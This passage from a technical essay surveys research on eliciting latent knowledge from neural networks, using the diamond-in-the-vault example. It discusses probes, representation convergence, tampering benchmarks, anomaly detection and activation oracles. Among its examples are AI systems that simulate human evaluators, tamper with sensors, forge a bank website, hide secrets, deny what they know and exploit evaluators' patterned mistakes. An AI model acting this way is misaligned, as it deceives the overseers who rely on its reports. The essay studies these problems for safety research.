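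One test used maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a note that someone agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Other versions added exclamation marks to one solution or changed its tense. The methods did worse when the added property was prominent. Another test used politicians' statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

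They also varied the share of safe examples in a training set of computer commands, using 50%, 99% and 100%. The 100% case shows a flaw in subtracting averages. If every command is safe, the answer "yes, this is suspicious" is always false, so all the "yes" versions share falsehood. Subtracting their average then removes what the probe is supposed to find. This matters for monitoring because a developer who wants to detect theft or sabotage will usually have very few examples of it.

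A third set mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A useful method should give confident answers to the maths problems and uncertain ones to the opinions. No method reliably did well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised probes, and combining unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, but both only partly helped.

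These results are evidence against the hope that truth can be found without labels, at least in the 2024 models tested, which had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence against Burns's later argument that a model with superhuman knowledge would have only a short list of truth-like features. Political leaning and a character's opinion could both be on that list. A search without labels might then find one of them first, but a few labels could still pick out truth.

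Even the unsupervised probes in these experiments used a few bits of information from labels. The team chose the layer where Burns's method worked best on the original maths problems, and for each direction they chose the end that scored better. The smaller model has 32 layers and each direction has two ends, so the team chose among 64 options, which supplied up to 6 bits.

### Choosing among candidates with a few labels

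The number of labels needed depends on whether you use them to train a new probe or to choose among existing candidates. A new linear probe on a layer of 4,096 numbers can normally fit any set of labels for up to about 4,000 cases, so a perfect fit to 100 labels is no evidence that the probe detects the concept.

Features that already exist can't be adjusted to fit the labels. If a developer has a list of 1,024 features and labels cases on which each wrong feature has an even chance of matching, a wrong feature has a 1 in 131,072 chance of matching 17 labels in a row. Seventeen labels therefore exclude all the wrong features with more than 99% certainty. For the 11.7 million active entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 31 labels give the same certainty.

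Excluding a wrong candidate takes more labels when it is nearly right. A feature that matches the intended concept in 99% of cases will agree with all of 100 random labels more than a third of the time, and excluding it with 99% probability takes about 460 labels. Excluding "the picture shows a diamond" with the same probability would take about 46,000 labels if it differs from "the diamond is in the vault" in one clip in 10,000.

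The developer can choose which clips to label instead of labelling them at random. Both candidates are functions of the network's state, so a computer can run them on a million unlabelled clips and pick out the hundred or so on which they disagree. One correct label on any of those clips decides between the candidates, although a person may have to open the vault and test the stone to get it.

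## Do separately trained learners form the same concepts?

A developer who has used labels to find "the diamond is in the vault" in one network would like to find it in the next one without collecting labels again. If separately trained networks form the same concepts and arrange them in the same way, a concept's position relative to the others could be enough to identify it. The same method might also match a network's concepts to a person's.

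### Matching by structure alone

Suppose a person rates how different three concepts are, and puts "diamond" and "ruby" 2 units apart, "diamond" and "vault" 5, and "ruby" and "vault" 6. A network has three unnamed states, with A and B 6 units apart, B and C 2, and A and C 5. There are six ways to pair the words with the states, so picking one takes 2.58 bits. Only pairing C with "diamond", B with "ruby" and A with "vault" preserves all three distances. The distances therefore supply all the bits, and nobody has to label a state. A symmetrical pattern, like the ring of four objects, would leave some bits missing.

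Real distances never match exactly, so researchers look for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. A common method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, minimises the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

(D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between items i and j in the first system, D′_kl is the distance between items k and l in the second, and Γ_ik is how strongly the method matches i with k. The search can settle on a poor match. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which compares people with video-processing AI models, therefore describes running the search repeatedly and keeping the result with the smallest mismatch.

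Most studies of similarity use an easier test, which takes the correct pairing as given and measures how strongly the two sets of distances correlate. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses both tests to compare vision networks with people's judgements of objects. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover the pairing from the distances. Suppose two systems both separate ten animals from ten tools but agree on nothing within each group. The correlation may be high, but the distances supply at most 16.5 of the 61.1 bits needed to pair all twenty items.

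*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applied both tests to colours. It compared similarity judgements from people with typical colour vision, people with atypical colour vision, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported that the human and language-model structures correspond. Colour is a favourable case because it can be described with a few dimensions and people have written about it at length.

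Matching without labels can still require a lot of human judgement. For 100 concepts, a person would have to rate 4,950 pairs for similarity, which takes about 41 hours at thirty seconds each. Naming the 100 matching states directly takes 525 bits, or under four and a half hours of yes-or-no questions at the same rate if every answer supplies a full bit. Matching without labels saves work only if the similarity judgements already exist, or if the distances come from another network whose concepts already have names.

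### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of the world. One reason they gave is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also expected larger networks to get closer to the best representation, if there is one, and training to favour simple solutions.

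"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that separately trained learners of a certain kind form the same concepts in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Such a learner represents two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. It measures their similarity as the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)). For example, if diamonds and vaults each appear in one scene in 100, chance would put them together in one scene in 10,000. If they actually appear together in one in 1,000, the ratio is 10, and its logarithm in base 2 is about 3.3. Counting pictures gives the same number as counting captions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions end up with the same similarities.

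The proof doesn't cover things that only one kind of data conveys. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in an image.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. With 1,024 pairs, chance gives about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

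Some apparent similarity comes from the way researchers measure it. Wider layers score higher on many measures even when the networks are unrelated, and reporting only the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper networks, which have more pairs to choose from. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only similarity above the level that usually remained after shuffling. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours.

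Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. This is a problem for methods that match vision models to language models by distance. A pattern of neighbours can also identify its members if it is irregular enough and its details match in both networks.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still shared 0.35 to 0.62 of their ten nearest neighbours in the larger collections. In one example, the vision model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about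 the same model of car.

When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. But even perfect agreement about the nearest 1% would provide only 6.6 of the 23.8 bits needed to identify one item among 15 million.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a larger collection. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues chose the larger collection to test finer distinctions. Two identical representations would agree at any scale, and the much higher scores for models of the same kind show that agreement is possible on this test.

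Better captions might close some of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, but extra length stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. Agreement on the full ordering of similarities remained at 51 to 58% of the level between two vision models. They also tested 55 language models, and recent ones did not continue the 2024 trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests.

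In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found the trend again with cleaner captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Ability at school maths did not correlate significantly with agreement. The best vision-language pairs scored above 0.3 for agreement, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of models of the same kind. But these tests again used 1,024 pictures, so they mostly concern the broad categories on which Koepke and colleagues also found agreement.

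Agreement on broad categories is not enough for the vault example. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the picture shows a diamond" have almost the same neighbours, so even a small disagreement between two networks could swap them.

### Translation without paired examples

Models of the same kind agree in much more detail. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning but usually can't be compared directly with another model's list. They trained a translator on one model's lists for a million passages and another model's lists for a million different passages, without indicating which passages had similar meanings.

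The translator converts either model's lists into a shared format, and from that format into lists for either model. It is trained without matching pairs. Translated lists must be hard to distinguish from genuine ones for a second network trained to tell them apart. A list translated to the other model and back must come back nearly unchanged, and passages whose lists were close together must still have similar lists after translation.

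The researchers then translated one model's lists for new passages and looked for the nearest of 8,192 lists from the other model. Picking the right one takes 13 bits. Across the 20 ordered pairs of five models, the nearest list was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time. Six pairs were easy because three of the models are built on the same older network, BERT, and their lists matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14 pairs, untranslated lists almost never matched.

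Standard matching algorithms, including Gromov-Wasserstein, also found almost no correct partners in those 14 combinations, even though Jha and colleagues gave them the set of possible answers. The correct partner ranked between about 2,700th and 3,900th on average, not much better than the 4,096th expected by chance. The two sets of lists shared enough structure to determine the pairing, but it took a better search method to find it.

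The translations worked less well on unfamiliar material, and on medical records, accuracy for one combination of models fell to 1%. Jha and colleagues also kept the best of several training runs, because this kind of training is unstable. They claim only that models with the same training objective and the same kind of data converge in this way. Their translator works on summaries of whole passages, so the result doesn't show that the models compute those summaries from the same internal concepts. Still, it shows that a developer could sometimes carry labels from one model to another, because after translation Jha and colleagues could infer what a passage was about using only the second model.

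*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when translation is possible between two languages that have no parallel texts and may differ in grammar and subject matter. It proves limits on how many examples are needed in two simplified models of language and tests them on artificial data. The results suggest that animal communication may be translatable if it is complex enough.

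A more complex language could make wrong translators easier to rule out. Suppose a wrong translator has a 50% chance of turning each message into something plausible, independently of the other messages. Each message then rules out about half of the wrong translators, as a one-bit label would, so about 1,010 messages would almost certainly be enough to pick out one of 2^1000 translators. In a richer language, a wrong translator should produce nonsense more often, so fewer messages would be needed. But no number of messages would rule out a translator whose errors are consistently plausible, such as a human simulator.

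### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders provide apparent evidence against shared concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting values.

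Paulo and Belrose then paired the entries one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its two directions, one for detecting the feature and one for rebuilding the activations, were both within about 46 degrees of its partner's. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. When they compared nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the other eight.

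Some unshared entries are meaningful. One clearly represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the other dictionary had no counterpart. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable. Earlier studies of that older type, with smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of entries were shared.

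Paulo and Belrose also report findings that suggest entries are not basic units. A second dictionary can break an entry into more specific ones, and a larger dictionary may replace one entry with several narrower ones. An entry for words that start with L may also stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own entry.

These results show that the tool is unstable. They can't show that two networks have different concepts, because both dictionaries describe the same network. But they weaken the assumption that a dictionary lists the network's own concepts, and a developer needs that assumption to get by with only 25 bits. A different seed would have given a different list, perhaps without the entry the developer needs.

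Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the entries that reappear across seeds account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable entries, which don't reappear, each have little effect, and most respond to rare surface details of the text. But together they reflect regions of the activation space that do reappear. For instance, each dictionary might contain a different pair of directions that span the same plane. The plane is then a better candidate than either direction for something in the network, and a developer who wants to specify one direction within it has to supply a few more bits.

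To find out whether two networks have different concepts, researchers would need to compare the overlap between the networks' dictionaries with the overlap between two dictionaries of the same network. If both overlaps are 30%, the low overlap between the networks is no evidence that their concepts differ.

### Concepts beyond human understanding

Networks might also agree on concepts that people don't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that people merely lack from "alien" ones, which people could not understand even with a good explanation. They conjecture that general-purpose AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour. In the strong version, people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time,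 good explanations and tools such as external memory; in the weak version, they could understand most of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either version. They also leave two main terms undefined, "most" and the class of intelligences the conjecture covers. They say that a convincing case against the weak version should make interpretability researchers reconsider their direction.

A single internal state that strongly affects what a network does, but that nobody could ever learn to understand, would refute the strong version. Such a case would be hard to establish, because failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that there is none. The weak version is easier to test. Researchers could replace a network's internal states with the values that their explanations predict, and measure how much of its ability remains. If that share kept falling as networks improved, despite better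 methods and more effort, the conjecture would look less likely. Finding that separately trained networks form the same concepts wouldn't offset this evidence, since every capable network might form the same alien concept.

### Agreement with people

Developers train many networks on overlapping text from the internet and use similar designs, so the networks may resemble one another even if the world has no single best description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, so convergence on human-like representations could reflect that goal. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations align but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

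Two predictors trained on the same vault footage could have exactly the same state, one that switches on for both diamonds and good fakes. Comparing them would not determine whether the state represents "diamond" and switches on for fakes by mistake, or represents "diamond or good fake". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how representations vary together can't resolve it.

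Contested concepts raise a different problem, because people don't share a single structure for a network to match. One person may place "harm" close to physical injury, and another may place it closer to insult or lost opportunity. Networks trained on what both people write could converge on a blend or represent each concept separately. Either way, the developer has to decide whose concept to use. Choosing among eight proposed standards of harm takes three bits of information, which the networks' agreement with one another doesn't provide.

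## Does a reading fixed on cases people can check hold elsewhere?

A developer can label only the cases that people can judge, but usually needs the reading for cases they can't. In the vault, a direct translator and a human simulator agree on all the easy clips, where people can tell whether the diamond is there. Suppose training initially makes the simulator four times as likely as the translator. Each easy label multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same. Enough labels will eliminate every other reading. The developer's reading will then be right about every easy clip, but it will have an 80% chance of being the simulator and only a 20% chance of being the translator, which is the intended reading.

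More labels on easy cases can't break this tie, but a tendency of training to favour translators might, and so might evidence other than labels. Researchers can't test either possibility on questions nobody can answer, so they use questions whose answers they know and withhold some of those answers from the method they are testing.

### Models that err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". For example, when asked whether an addition is right, Bob's rule is to accept the result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. For questions about whether one sentence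 implies or contradicts another, the rule is to look for words such as "not" and "never".

The team trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true case above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The best method scored 0.79 on average, closing about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to give Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on Alice's correct answers (0.87). It closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes trained with correct labels for Bob's questions scored about as well as probes trained and tested on Alice's, so the activations contain the answer. The method falls short because labels on easy questions don't fully specify how to read it.

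On Alice's questions, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model is about to give" are the same, so the labels fit both readings. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers mostly continued to track the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe does almost as well on the training questions as at the best layer. A developer can follow this rule without labels for hard questions, but the evidence for it comes largely from hard questions with known answers, and nobody could check whether it had chosen well for the vault.

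The experiment also tested Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels. It closed 54% of the gap when the team fitted the probe to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is discouraging, because the method's main attraction is that it can use cases nobody can label.

The quirky models are easier than the vault in one respect. Bob's rule gives the wrong answer to many of Alice's easy questions, so the labels are evidence against it, whereas a human simulator answers every easy question correctly. Fine-tuning also rewarded each model for giving the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which probably made that answer easier to find in the activations.

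### Sensors that can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four data sets in which an unwanted reading fits every trusted label. One is a version of the vault in code. Each case is a short Python program that begins with a list, the vault, containing an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few commands. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

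In one case, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has changed the vault's code so that it always reports full shine and prints "Diamond". All three measurements are therefore still positive after the theft.

The trusted cases use only 29 simple types of command, which never make the measurements wrong. The untrusted cases can also use 76 other types, some of which do. A network learns to predict the measurements in both kinds of case, but no method may use the true answers for the untrusted ones. In every trusted case, "the diamond is in the vault" and "all three measurements are positive" are either both true or both false. Roger and colleagues score a method by the chance that it ranks a case with a real diamond above a case in which all the measurements are wrong.

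Their best method uses cases in which the measurements disagree. If the vault reports full shine but the printout contains no diamond, something has probably interfered with a measurement. A probe learns to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to cases in which all the measurements are positive, where it scored 0.93. Another probe, which scored 0.91, learns to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones when all the measurements are positive, in the hope that the fakes look stranger than the real diamonds. The paper describes these results in one place as close to the score of a probe trained on the true answers and in another as well short of it.

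A developer also needs a cutoff to decide which cases to reject. The team treated the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for real diamonds and one for fakes, and set a cutoff intended to miss 5% of the fakes. The two probes missed 3.8% and 3.5% of them.

Neither probe needs labels for hard cases. The better one gets the missing bit from failed tampering, which leaves traces that successful tampering may share. The method therefore needs more than one measurement, and tampering attempts that sometimes fail to fool every one.

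The methods did worse on the other data sets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and may forge the bank's website instead. The best probe clearly beat simpler methods but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on the trusted stories ranked fake successes above real ones. In another, the methods had to judge whether a program that passed its tests was correct. None beat the simplest baselines, but the network was also poor at predicting the test results, so its activations may not have contained the answer. The researchers produced the tampering themselves in all four data sets and did not train any system to get past the detectors.

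In later studies, researchers trained the hidden knowledge into the model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a "Taboo" model that keeps a single word secret. Methods that examine the model's internal states reliably extracted the word, but none came close to perfect accuracy even on this simple task. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds a model that follows a concealed instruction and another that knows the user's gender but denies knowing it when asked. Because the researchers chose the secret in these tests, they know exactly what to look for and do not have to decide whether an unfamiliar state matches a human concept.

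### What rewarding true answers can achieve

A developer might train the system to answer questions honestly instead of building a probe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, work out when this can succeed. They use causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and mark which variables are an agent's decisions and reward. One diagram describes the environment and another describes the agent's beliefs about it.

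An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own diagram, given what the agent observes. A system that assigns a 51% probability to the diamond being in the vault is therefore honest if it says that the diamond is there, even if it doesn't report how confident it is.

An honest answer can be false. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, a referee who follows them gives an honest but false answer. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, and so overrules a correct call. That answer is also honest but false, this time because of the referee's own mistaken belief.

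Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the agent's diagram, but they can sometimes reward it indirectly. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee is paid for each correct one, the referee's best policy is to call whatever seems most likely, which is honest. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers are identical when the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer and the agent is capable enough to have learned accurately how its environment works.

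Someone has to check the answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will give the answers the evaluator would approve, not the honest ones. Random mistakes are less serious, because an agent can't learn to predict them. Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training may make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of programs as working or faulty, but would miss certain subtle bugs in other programs. An agent that predicts whether a program works and an agent that predicts what the engineer would say earn the same reward in training. A training method that doesn't favor one equally successful agent over another may produce either.

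The paper's title is a stronger claim than this theorem supports. The theorem proves that training may produce the wrong agent, not how often it will. It also applies only to methods that have no preference among agents that perform equally well, so it does not rule out methods that inspect internal states or penalise long computations. But the proof assumes that the developers and the agent share exactly the same variables, so the bit that separates an honest agent from a simulator can be missing even when the system's ontology is the same as ours and nothing needs translating.

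### Flagging unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the vault problem originated, has since worked on a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. It flags cases where the network predicts a diamond on the screen for something other than the usual reason. The developer does not have to say which state means "diamond".

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on, and it moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists who don't know the rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. By chance, A should fire and B should fire 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time, 100 times as often. The scientists suspect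 that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

The scientists train a network to predict the sensor readings. Suppose it does this by filling a grid at random and applying the rules. Then an explanation of the extra firings is that the starting grid sometimes contains the five cells, nothing gets in their way, and so they pass A and reach B 100 steps later. When a new pair of firings occurs, a program can check whether those events happened in the network's simulation, without the scientists having to describe a glider.

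A full explanation would also cover rarer causes. Another small pattern, the acorn, might grow until it sets off both sensors. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and acorns account for the rest. ARC's method flags a new case if any explanation accounts for nearly all of the correlation in training, say 99.9%, but does not cover that case. An explanation that leaves out acorns meets this requirement, so the method flags every case caused by an acorn.

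In the vault, the usual reason the picture shows a diamond is that one is there. An explanation that ignores camera tampering still covers nearly all the training clips, so the method should flag a clip where the thief has tampered with the camera, however convincing the footage looks. The developer supplies ordinary cases and a threshold instead of labels for hard cases.

The method's main weakness is that it can flag cases that are unusual but not false. If a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, forms by chance, real gliders pass both sensors, but the method flags them because they did not start in the usual way. It might likewise flag a diamond that is safe only because of a new kind of lock. ARC suggested looking for the latest common cause of both firings, which would be the glider passing A rather than the way it formed. ARC was not sure this would work.

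The method could also flag every new case. Any new case has some property that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells. Someone could split the usual explanation into one part for cases with that property and another for cases without it. The second part still covers almost all of the training data but leaves out the new case, so the method could flag it. ARC hopes to exclude such splits, for example by considering only parts of a single explanation that never mentions the property.

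A critic argued online that nobody could refute the approach. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe even though the usual explanation for a safe-looking picture still applies. But if "knowing" that something is wrong just means that the usual explanation fails, no such case is possible. The reply was that people can look for networks that carry out a complicated plan to fool the sensors even though no explanation distinguishes this from normal operation, and that this search doesn't depend on how anyone defines knowledge. Researchers could also try the method on networks with known hidden behaviours and count how many it catches. The reply is convincing in principle, but these tests need an exact definition of an explanation and a way to find one, and ARC had neither for networks in general.

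The detectors that researchers have tested are much simpler, and measure how far a network's internal states are from those on trusted cases. Mallen and colleagues fitted one only to Alice's easy questions, and it scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

That score may have depended partly on the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that a detector could do well just by detecting that "Alice" was absent. They replaced the two names with 16 names of each kind, fitted the detectors to four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on names not used in the fitting. In a comparison on one model, this made detection worse or no better on all but one task. The best detectors that used only trusted data averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The Llama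 scores were close to chance on several non-arithmetic tasks. On some of these tasks, but not all, Llama had hardly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect.

The detectors scored about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree as on questions where they differ. A flag therefore indicates that the model is working in its unusual way, but its answer may still be right. ARC wants this from an anomaly detector, but it leaves the developer to find out which flagged answers are false.

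*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to examining the reasons for a model's behaviour, by estimating how far the trusted data account for what the model does on a new case. On language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, the method consistently scored above 0.98. It also worked when an attacker had disguised the activations. The evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary, and a planted behaviour may stand out more than one that develops in ordinary training.

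### Turning activations into sentences

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, instead of training a separate probe for each concept. They start with a copy of the model under study, insert activations from the original into an early layer of the copy, ask a question in ordinary language, and train the copy to answer it. The training data's roughly one million examples include conversations about activations, yes/no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

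An answer from an oracle like this is useful only if "the diamond is in the vault" means the same thing in the answer as it does to the developer. The training examples fix that meaning only for the cases they cover, so the developer may have to provide more information than a question in English.

The oracle can also be right without reading what the model represents. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion problem. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Suppose the text is a report that the vault's camera shows a diamond. The oracle could recover the report and conclude that the diamond is safe, even if the model's state represents a theft. It would then answer as a human simulator does, from the visible evidence. The paper proposes better training conversations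 and activations from more layers and positions, but these changes are expected to solve only part of the problem.

A test can separate reading from guessing if the text doesn't reveal the answer. One such test gives the same text to two models that differ only in what they have learned. An oracle that works from the text alone would have to give the same answer for both. Taboo models, each with a different secret word, are suitable if the activations come from text that contains no clue to the word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses Taboo models for a related comparison, between oracles whose training differed only in whether the activations came from the original model or from one with a secret word. It reports that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle has a blind spot for the concept a developer asks about, its failure to report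 that concept is no evidence that the concept is absent.

Questions about a model's beliefs are harder to test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers average the results over both orders of the two options, because the oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last. This removes one source of error, but it doesn't distinguish a model that believes it is being tested from a prompt that looks like a test, because an oracle that reconstructs the prompt can classify the text directly.

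### Readings after further training

A correct reading can also become wrong when the network changes. If further training turns the direction for "diamond" by 30 degrees, a linear probe fitted beforehand still picks up 87% of the signal. It picks up half at 60 degrees and none at 90.

There is little direct evidence about how quickly this happens. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most of the behaviours that researchers have trained into test models. But a behaviour can disappear while the concept behind it remains. In the quirky models, fine-tuning changed the answers to Bob's questions, but probes could still read the correct answers. Those probes were trained after the fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that a probe trained beforehand would have kept working.

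Activation oracles depend more heavily on readings staying correct when the model changes. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on the original model's activations, then applied them to fine-tuned versions without retraining. This saves a lot of work if fine-tuning leaves the concepts mostly where they were. But if it moves one of them, the oracle may still answer fluently, with no sign in the wording that anything is wrong.

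A developer can keep a set of labelled easy cases and rerun the probe on them after each stage of training. A drop in accuracy would show that the direction had changed, and the developer could then fit a new probe with the same labels. But the check would miss a change in which the state came to express "the picture shows a diamond", because that concept and the original one agree on all the easy cases.

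The risk is greater if the developer uses the reading as a reward. The reading then becomes the evaluator, and Friedl and colleagues' result about learnable mistakes applies to any evaluator, human or not. A probe that scores 0.79 makes many mistakes, and if they follow a pattern, training can favour a system that exploits them over one that keeps the diamond safe. Roger and colleagues say they have yet to test their own detectors for this by training agents to avoid actions that the detectors would flag.
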